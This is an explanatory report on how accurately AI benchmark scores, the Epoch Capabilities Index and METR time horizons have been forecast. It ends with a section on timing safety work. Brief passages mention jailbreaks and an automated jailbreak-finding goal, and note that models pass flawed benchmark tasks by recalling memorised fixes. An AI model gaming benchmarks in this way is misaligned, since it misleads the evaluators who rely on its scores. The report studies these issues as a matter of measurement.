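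The format of a benchmark's questions can affect how predictable its scores are as much as their content does. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores well when they scored models by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. In the more common format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, which they found models could not do until they had several billion parameters. Scores on the same benchmark can therefore appear to rise smoothly or suddenly with scale, depending on the format, and a forecast for one format may be of little use for predicting the other.

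The relationship between loss and benchmark score can be hard to see if a study covers too narrow a range of models. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used the same tests. In one, BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend, but only because the models' losses were too similar. In the other, which covered a wider range, scores rose as loss fell.

Forecasts also work better within one family of models than across several. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds closely to capability when the training data stays the same, even if the architecture or tokeniser changes. When the data changes, the relationship may no longer hold. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both sets of models had the same relationship between loss and score when loss was measured on C4. When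 it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

Even within one model family, later fine-tuning can change scores substantially with no change in the compute used for initial training, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out. The benefit of extra training can also depend on model size. When Meta added practice problems from GSM8K and MATH to the end of training, its 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Extrapolating from the smaller model would have overestimated the larger model's gains.

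## Are combined capability measures easier to forecast than single benchmarks?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is easy to forecast when the pace of progress is steady. A straight line through its scores up to August 2025 predicts the best score of June 2026 to within a point. But the pace roughly doubled in 2024, and a line fitted to scores from before that change would now be more than a year behind the actual scores.

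### How the index compares models that took different tests

The formula behind the index can be rearranged to give the gap between a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D, where α is the benchmark's slope:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easy one and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Z takes both and scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, Z is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. Model Y takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so it is 20 points more capable than X, even though X and Y have no test in common.

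Real scores are never this consistent, so Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all of them. Steep benchmarks have more influence on a model's estimated capability when the model is close to their difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If a model scores 60% on both, its estimated capability is 150.5 based on WeirdML and 147.3 based on ARC-AGI. Five percentage points of luck would shift the first estimate by about 2.6 index points and the second by about 1. If the two tests are equally noisy, the combined estimate should therefore be closer to 147.3 than to 150.5.

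The calculation doesn't use models' release dates or the amount of compute they used, yet the best scores have risen in nearly straight lines over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, uses these trends to make simple forecasts. Because the index has no maximum, forecasters don't have to guess when progress will level off, as they do with percentage scores.

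In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the model. It starts with wide ranges for every capability and difficulty, then narrows them to values consistent with the scores. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Barry (2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*) explains that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare AI models directly. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

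The new version also depends on some arbitrary choices. Its formula can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI counts such scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken alone would put a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 46 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, but the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

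Forecasters also have to allow for revisions to existing scores. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results, and Astra's rose from 166 in September to 169 in November without any change to the model. That increase equals between two and three months of progress at the recent pace. The Bayesian method may not be the main cause of the increase, because it changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

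### How well has the trend held?

Epoch AI first reported the acceleration around the end of 2025. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year since. A later Epoch AI analysis instead dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It finds growth of 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models and 14 for the best reasoning models. The earlier rate is uncertain partly because few old models have scores on enough of the same tests. For GPT-3.5, from March 2022, plausible scores ranged from 104 to 122.

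The table shows how some simple extrapolations would have done. The first starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held the record in June 2024 with a score of 130. The second is a straight line fitted to the six reasoning models that set records up to GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Forecast | Target date | Predicted | Best score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year from June 2024 | June 2025 | 138 | 147.5 | 9.5 too low |
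| 8 points a year from June 2024 | November 2026 | 149 | 174 | 25 too low |
| Line through reasoning models to August 2025 | June 2026 | 162 | 162.5 | 0.5 too low |
| Line through reasoning models to August 2025 | November 2026 | 168 | 174 | 6 too low |
| Cotra's median, January 2026 | End of 2026 | 169 | 174 so far | At least 5 too low |

(The best scores for 2025 and June 2026 are from Epoch AI's September 2026 calculation, and 174 is from the new version.)

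The pre-2024 trend was a poor predictor even over one year. OpenAI's o1 passed a score of 138 in December 2024, six months before the trend would have reached it, and GPT-5 passed 149 in August 2025, 15 months early. That error is similar to those in forecasts of training compute and of some benchmarks, so combining many tests did not keep forecasts accurate when the pace of progress changed.

The line fitted to reasoning models forecast extremely well for ten months, but choosing that line benefits from hindsight. In August 2025, a forecaster might reasonably have fitted one line to every record since GPT-4. That line predicts between 158 and 159 for June 2026, which is about 4 points too low, or roughly three months of progress at the recent pace. Even the less accurate line was therefore fairly close once the acceleration was well under way.

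The most recent record is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to 13 reasoning models up to June 2026, projected a score between 165 and 166 for September, when Astra scored 166. For mid-November it projected 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, which is about five months ahead of the trend but barely inside the interval. Even if the trend had not changed, about one new record in 20 should land above the top of such an interval. Some of the gap may also come from the revisions that raised Astra's score by 3 points. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's growing contribution to AI research could be speeding up progress, but stress that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

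Choosing a curve is still a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Its analysts fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added another observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their errors in predicting up to six months ahead. For the ECI, the time horizon and a combined mathematics index, the most accurate choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures. Forecasters could not have drawn the second line in mid-2024, because the first reasoning model had not yet come out.

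On a fourth measure, built from WeirdML results, a single straight line worked best and the analysts found no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions labs have been training for. But the analysts had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a change.

Cotra's forecast of the index allows a rough comparison with single benchmarks. She expected the best score to rise by 15 points in 2026, and it has already risen by 20. Her error so far is about a quarter of the error from predicting no change. The same ratio averaged about a fifth for the AI Digest respondents' median forecasts of five benchmarks in 2025. By this measure the index was no easier to forecast than single benchmarks, although one person's forecast of one number is weak evidence.

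### What one number hides

Astra's results show that models with similar index scores can be quite different. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares Astra with Fable 5.1 using the September scores.

| Model | All benchmarks | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

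All three indices use the same scale, so Astra's mathematics score of 170 means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. The 6-point gap between its mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress. Someone who correctly forecast that Astra would set the overall record could still have been wrong about which model was best at programming.

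People's abilities fit a single scale even less well. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

The acceleration may also be narrower than a speedup in general capability. Epoch AI's analysts note that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Labs have worked especially hard on these subjects, where answers are easy to check. Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would raise their index scores more than their abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI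 expects of an employee.

Some labs track their own progress with internal indices. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind said its index had risen at a steady rate until its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, and did not think AI had significantly sped up its research. Although Argon was well above the company's own trend, it was not ahead of the field. It scored 166 on the public index, tied with Fable 5.1, while the industry-wide trend for that month was about 167.

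METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to a summary by Globaia, a science-communication group, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's published one mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. DeepMind and Anthropic may really be progressing at different rates, but outsiders can't rule out that the two indices measure different things.

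### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the other widely used combined measure. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones. On the revised test, the horizon had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling about every three and a half months.

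The ECI gives a similar result. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months. Epoch AI also found that the horizon's growth sped up by about 40% in October 2024. But the two measures are not fully independent evidence, because both depend heavily on programming tasks and people tend to design such tests around tasks that current models can almost do.

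Recent results have exceeded the forecasts from both rates. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Four and a half months later, the original rate would give a horizon of about 7.5 hours, and the faster rate 11 to 12 hours. By April 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was roughly 17 hours. That is within a factor of two of the faster forecast, and METR has given a margin of error of about a factor of two for its measurements. The comparison is imprecise because the Opus 4.5 figure comes from the older set of tasks.

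METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, so Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 may be impossible to score properly. A horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can only measure it if it has enough tasks that are too long for the best models. The measure can therefore saturate much like an ordinary benchmark.

The LEAP panel forecast the 80% horizon, which is much shorter because it requires more reliable success. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the best published figure was 1.5 hours.

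| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April. That result was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months left. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, another five or six weeks of progress would have been enough to pass all three.

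The near-term medians almost exactly matched the old trend. Starting from 1.5 hours in April and doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year, while the faster rate of tenfold a year gives about 7.5 hours. The panellists may not have calculated it this way, but they seem to have given little weight to the acceleration METR had reported a few months earlier.

The experts' longer-range forecast implies an even sharper slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would require the horizon to double only about once every two and a half to three years. Perhaps some experts expected an obstacle that would not show up in the short-range forecast. They may also have answered a question about a distant-sounding milestone without checking their answer against the growth rate, as respondents to the AI Impacts surveys may have done.

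### Looking for something better than the horizon

The AI Futures Project used to rely on the time horizon to forecast when AI would be able to automate programming at a leading lab. It defines this as the point when the lab would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By mid-2026 it had added two other methods because it saw two serious problems with the time horizon.

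It isn't clear what time horizon an AI would need to automate programming, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the horizon's growth will speed up as models improve, and different assumptions lead to very different forecast dates for that automation.

The group's preferred alternative is "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially, the time left is

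T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is uplift today, U is the level at which programming is automated, and T is the doubling time. One of the group's forecasters estimated that u was 2, U was 20 and T was five months, which gives about 21 months.

The target is easier to define than a time horizon, but the starting value is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. With the other numbers unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a forecast of 13 months, and 1.2 gives 33 months. The group thinks employees probably overestimate the effect. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

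The other new method uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers. One forecaster got similar dates from all three methods, which slightly increased his confidence. However, he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the group acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

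### Predicting one benchmark from a combined measure

If a combined measure is predictable, forecasters could extrapolate it and then convert the result into a score on a particular benchmark. The conversion can magnify small errors, especially for a benchmark such as ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply as the combined measure increases. Forecasting a combined measure of 146 when the actual value is 150 would make the predicted ARC-AGI score 19 points too low.

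In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational scaling laws", which use the scores of about 100 publicly available models and require no new training. They reduced each model's results on standard benchmarks to a few underlying abilities, then fitted S-shaped curves relating those abilities to performance on harder tasks. Using the results of weaker models, they could predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks. But to forecast when a given score will be reached, a forecaster must also predict when a model with the necessary abilities will appear.

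*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release dates to extrapolate models' Elo ratings, then used the ratings to predict scores on three agent benchmarks. The Elo ratings come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The forecasts came out in February 2025, just after the AI Digest survey closed, so they can be compared with human forecasts of the same benchmarks.

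| Benchmark | Forecast from Elo, January 2026 | AI Digest median, end of 2025 | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

(For the first two benchmarks, the Elo forecasts assume that developers work hard to get the best performance from their models. With little effort, the forecasts were 54% and 55%.)

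The Elo method predicted scores about as well as the survey respondents on SWE-bench Verified and slightly better on Cybench, but its error on RE-Bench was more than ten times theirs. It predicted a RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, but AI had passed that level by the end of 2025. The paper had warned that its forecasts did not account for a large increase in the compute models use while working on a problem, and this compute did increase as reasoning models improved.

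The paper's uncertainty ranges also left more room for delay than for early success. Its best guess for when a score would reach 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from eight months earlier (April 2026) to 28 months later (April 2029). By the end of 2025, the best score was already 82%, well above the 66% that the same method had predicted for January.

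## Why do single benchmarks surprise forecasters?

A benchmark score can surprise forecasters because AI as a whole improved faster or slower than they expected, or because something unusual happened on that one benchmark. Averaging many benchmarks cancels most of the surprises that affect only one of them, but it doesn't correct a wrong forecast of the overall pace.

### Shared and separate error

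Suppose the error in a benchmark forecast is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every benchmark that year, and a separate part, which is different for each. If s and e are the typical sizes of the two parts, and the separate parts are unrelated, the typical error in the average of n benchmarks is

√(s² + e²/n)

With a shared error of 5 points and a separate error of 15, averaging has the following effect.

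| Benchmarks averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 points |
| 4 | 9.0 points |
| 25 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 5.2 points |

The error never falls below 5 points, however many benchmarks the forecaster adds to the average. The shared part of the error makes up about three-quarters of the variance in the average of 25 benchmarks but only a tenth on a single benchmark, so someone who studies one benchmark at a time could easily miss it. The shared part will average out over many years if it varies at random from year to year, but not if forecasters repeat the same mistake every year.

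*How good is Mythos?* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks, but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. So one or two months of that lead were specific to SWE-bench Pro, perhaps because the model had memorised some answers.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Models may have a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, that helps with every subject. Or companies may work on each subject separately, for example by buying training data for it, and make sure each new model improves in most of them. In the second case, a company could stop working on one subject, and scores in that subject would stall while the others kept rising. Past correlations would then be less reliable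 for predicting scores.

### Adding points instead of multiplying odds

Forecasters can also go wrong by treating every percentage point as equal. A better unit for an S-shaped curve is the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the logarithm of a benchmark's odds, called the log-odds, rises linearly with capability.

| Rise in score | Odds multiply by | Rise in log-odds |
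|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 1.23 | 0.20 |

In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is almost as large as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%.

If the best score on a benchmark rose from 2% to 10% last year, a forecaster who adds another 8 points each year expects 18%, 26% and 34% over the next three years. But the odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of 5.4, and multiplying them by 5.4 each year gives 38%, 77% and 95%. At high scores, adding points gives the higher forecast instead. If a score has just risen from 60% to 80%, adding another 20 points gives 100%, while multiplying the odds by the same factor again gives 91%.

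Todd made this mistake in some of his forecasts, but he says he had corrected it by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterward.

The arithmetic explains only part of the largest miss. The Hypermind crowd predicted that the best MATH score would rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, an increase of 0.67 in log-odds. It actually rose to 50.3%, an increase of 2.61. Even on this better scale, the crowd expected only about a quarter of the improvement that occurred.

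Log-odds can also mislead. A forecast that multiplies odds can be much too high, as the S-curve through early FrontierMath scores was for the end of 2025. *General capability* warns that benchmark data may show only which model is better, not by how much, in which case no scale measures ability evenly. And if guessing earns a score g, or faulty questions limit the best possible score to c, the forecaster should replace the ordinary odds with (p − g)/(c − p), where p is the model's score. If the best possible score is 60%, a model that scores 40% has already reached two-thirds of it.

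### New methods and targeted training

The MATH record jumped because Minerva combined several methods that nobody had yet used together on the benchmark. One commenter on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the first Hypermind results, suggested that mathematics scores may be especially prone to jumps. Once a model can reliably do elementary algebra, it can solve many problems that it previously failed because it lacked that skill.

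OpenAI's o3 had a similar effect on FrontierMath. People who answered Binksmith and colleagues' survey before o3 was announced expected the log-odds of the FrontierMath score to rise by about 1.7 by the end of the following year. The actual rise was 3.5, and o3 accounted for roughly 70–80% of it before that year began.

People who had seen o3 instead made forecasts that were too high. In May 2025, an analyst at Epoch AI expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by December. He still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable forecast at the time, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and a model that could solve both kinds would score about 75%. But he now thinks he read too much into one jump in scores. The difficulty levels also did not predict well which problems models could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an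 answer from an informal argument.

A new method can surprise forecasters even if it is only a shortcut. Some respondents gave low forecasts for OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, because language models are bad at interpreting what is on a screen. But few people knew when the survey was open that models can do many of the tasks without the graphical interface. The median forecast was about 13 points too low.

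Targeted training is easier to foresee, but its effect is hard to estimate. According to Epoch AI, some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. The AI Digest respondents overestimated how much this work would help.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose much faster than scores on the older SWE-bench Verified, although the two benchmarks contain similar tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro in eight months, a rise of 2.6 in log-odds. Scores on Verified rose by less than 1.0 in log-odds in all of 2025. A forecast for Pro based on Verified's pace would have been far too low.

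### Unpublished scores and disputed rules

Forecasters have to predict both the scores and when they will be published. Minerva's score counted for 2022 only because Google published it on the last possible day. GPT-4's MMLU score existed for months before the public saw it, and commenters on *AI forecasting two years in* disagreed about whether people who knew it should have used it in their forecasts. One wanted the crowd's prediction to be as accurate as possible, while another pointed out that testers had promised OpenAI confidentiality. Steinhardt also knew of several ways to improve GPT-4's MMLU score, but the improvements could not count because nobody had formally measured them.

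In Open Philanthropy's analysis of the Metaculus tournament, Prieto looked at the ten biggest misses and saw no obvious common cause. None seemed to come from a paper published just before the deadline.

Forecasters can predict too low because they expect labs to hide results. This contributed to the low forecasts for Cybench, the hacking benchmark, and perhaps for OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did. But Epoch AI thinks secrecy was a minor factor in that forecast, because respondents had the same reason to doubt OpenAI's other ratings. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but they underestimated how much models could help people with basic training create known ones.

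Rules about tools can affect scores as much as a year of progress. The forecasting questions on MATH excluded systems that used a calculator or ran code, and the record in June 2023 was 69.6%. A paper published that August reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. A commenter who had helped collect human scores on the benchmark defended the rule, arguing that a contestant with a computer can often try 1,000 possible answers and keep the one that works, so the test would no longer measure problem-solving.

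Forecasters can easily misjudge a benchmark's rules. On Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, someone listed a ban on tools as a reason to expect a lower score, but Epoch AI lets models run Python code when it tests them on FrontierMath. It may also matter which version of a model counts. A note added to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that OpenAI reported 32% for its best internal version, and that the public version could not reach that score.

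### Faulty questions

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, and faulty problems may be part of the reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 could not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). One problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, which caused many correct solutions to fail.

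If no model could pass any of those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 percentage points above the record at the end of 2025, 80.9%. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems were keeping scores around 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10%.

Scores can exceed the apparent ceiling set by flawed problems. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. To reach that score, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed problems. Some models pass such problems because the published fixes were in their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled release notes that mentioned a required setting missing from the problem description.

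An uncertain ceiling also makes a high score hard to interpret. A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* had a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, and it implied that the 50% horizon had jumped from 6 hours to 34. The commenter had never published the method because the horizon could be almost anything if the ceiling is unknown.

FrontierMath had even more faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. If models got no credit for those problems, they could score at most 58%, below both the analyst's 75% and the 85% in the Metaculus question. One Metaculus forecaster had guessed an error rate of about 10%. According to Backlist, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, so faulty questions are a bigger problem for forecasting scores than for forecasting which model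 will lead.

Some benchmark faults raise scores rather than lower them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The faults included tests that rejected correct programs and tests that accepted incomplete ones. The best score was already 80.3%, so the top model must have passed many of the broken tasks.

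### How people choose new benchmarks

Researchers usually build a benchmark from tasks that current models fail. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes traditional benchmarks as short, text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts answer much better than AI. Scores therefore start low, at the bottom of the S-curve, where each improvement in models adds only a few points. Forecasters who extrapolate from those small gains will predict scores that are too low once models reach the steep part of the curve.

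This choice also makes large errors on individual benchmarks more likely. Models may fail a new test because they lack one particular skill, or because nobody has tried to train them for it, and labs can sometimes fix such problems quickly. Questions that are easy to grade are also easy to use for reinforcement learning. A few benchmarks take longer to saturate, such as GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, but models have now saturated it too.

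### What forecasters get wrong

Some forecasters don't extrapolate at all. In the AI Digest survey, those who predicted scores below 0.9 on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, gave little reasoning beyond calling their answer a naive guess. Others predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the theoretical maximum, probably because they had not checked whether there was one. The median of 1.1 was almost exactly right, so these errors largely cancelled out.

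Other forecasters look at the trend and expect it to slow. Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people who are good at short-term questions learn that things usually change more slowly than expected. This habit can give them an excellent record until something large happens. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring each year, then for about 50 years on average, forecasters who say 0% will look slightly better than those who say 2%. He also notes that most platforms pay forecasters badly or not at all, and that Metaculus's scoring encouraged people to answer many questions instead of researching a few.

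In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so their caution seems to have been specific to AI rather than a general habit of expecting little change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast an even lower cost of $3.50.

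Forecasters may also be too sure of themselves. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) observes that many people hold very confident opinions about where AI is going, and would have been equally confident five years earlier. He launched a survey for readers of his website partly for this reason. Research on other subjects supports his concern. *Overconfident Pessimism* cites a typical finding that the ranges people are 80% sure of contain the truth only 30–40% of the time.

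AI forecasters have often done better than that. The AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges were about right on benchmarks, although only a minority gave ranges, and those respondents were probably more careful than the rest. Alexander found that only one milestone in the 2016 survey of AI researchers had fallen outside the 90% range by 2023. The Hypermind crowd, by contrast, was badly overconfident about MATH and MMLU in its first year.

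A slightly wider forecast range can make a surprise much less likely. In 2022, Steinhardt and the tournament's experts had almost the same median forecast for MATH in 2024, about 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed theirs.

### Are the misses shared or separate?

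If forecasters have no bias and their errors are mostly independent, about half of their median forecasts should be too low and half too high. A good median already allows for the large upward jumps that new methods cause and for the fact that records cannot fall. The table counts the group forecasts of benchmark scores covered so far, using the experts' median where there was more than one group.

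| Forecasts | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, June 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| Hypermind, June 2023 | 2 | 0 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 3 | 0 |
| AI Digest, end of 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| LEAP, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro | 2 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 16 forecasts were too low. If the questions were independent and the forecasters unbiased, that would happen about once in 500 tries. Leaving out two AI Digest forecasts that were almost exactly right, 12 of 14 were too low, which would happen about once in 150 tries.

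However, the questions are far from independent. MATH and MMLU appear in both Hypermind rows and again in the tournament, FrontierMath appears twice, and a single model often set several of the records. A stricter test counts each year from 2022 to 2025 as one case. Forecasts were mostly too low in all four years. If forecasts were equally likely to be mostly too high or mostly too low each year, they would miss in the same direction all four years one time in eight, so the evidence for a lasting bias is suggestive but weak.

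The sizes of the errors are even weaker evidence of an error shared across benchmarks. On the four AI Digest benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecasts were too low by an average of 6.6 points, but the individual errors ranged from 7 points too high to 20 too low. With so much variation between only four benchmarks, an average at least that far from zero would occur about one time in three without any shared error.

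There is also evidence against a lasting bias. In a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one commenter warned against drawing strong conclusions from MATH and MMLU, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts had found weak signs that people expected too much progress from AI. Prieto's later analysis partly resolves this conflict, because it found that the crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 do not fit that pattern. She came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

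If the shared error is real, it could come from the forecasters' arithmetic or from a wrong guess at the pace of AI. Forecasters who add points to the starting score should guess too low when that score is low and too high when it is high. The AI Digest results roughly fit this, because the only forecast that was too high was for SWE-bench Verified, which started above 50%. But Hypermind's forecast for MMLU in 2023 was about 14 points too low even though the starting score was 67.5%, so arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation.

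A combined index such as Epoch AI's averages out much of the error specific to each benchmark. Because it is built on log-odds, it also avoids the mistake of projecting scores by adding a fixed number of percentage points. It does not prevent errors caused by a change in the pace of AI progress, which made forecasts of both the index and METR's time horizon too low.

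## Which forecasts are accurate enough to plan safety work around?

Year-ahead forecasts of combined measures of AI capability have often been off by about six months or less. They are accurate enough for a lab to decide how often to test new models, but not to predict when its models will become dangerous, because nobody knows how capable a model must be to do serious harm.

### Decisions that depend on forecasts

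| Decision | What someone must predict | How far ahead | Cost if AI improves faster than predicted | Cost if it improves more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to have safeguards ready | When a model will reach a dangerous capability | Up to a year | The lab holds back its model or releases it unprotected | Safeguards sit idle or block harmless requests |
| How often to test models | How much models can improve between tests | Weeks or months | A model becomes dangerous before anyone notices | The lab wastes time and money on tests |
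| What research to start now | Which problems future systems will pose | Several years | Solutions arrive too late | Researchers study problems before they have realistic systems to study |
| Where to set legal thresholds | Which models will be dangerous once the law applies | Several years | Dangerous models escape the rules | Developers of harmless models bear the cost |

Some safeguards take most of a year to build. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal on 19 February 2026 for its own system to find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic warned that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict. It aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026, after seven and a half months.

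A lab whose safety work falls behind may have to delay its products. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Being late usually costs more than being early, and this changes the date a lab should plan for. Suppose that a month without a needed safeguard costs k times as much as a month of having it ready too soon. Let F be the probability that the danger has arrived by the planned date. Moving that date back a month saves one month's cost if the danger has not arrived, but costs k times as much if it has. The lab should stop moving the date back when

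kF = 1 − F, or F = 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 1, the lab should plan for the median date. If k is 9, the lab should be ready by the date when there is only a 10% chance that the danger has arrived, so a survey's median forecast is of little use to it.

### How well have people forecast dangerous capabilities?

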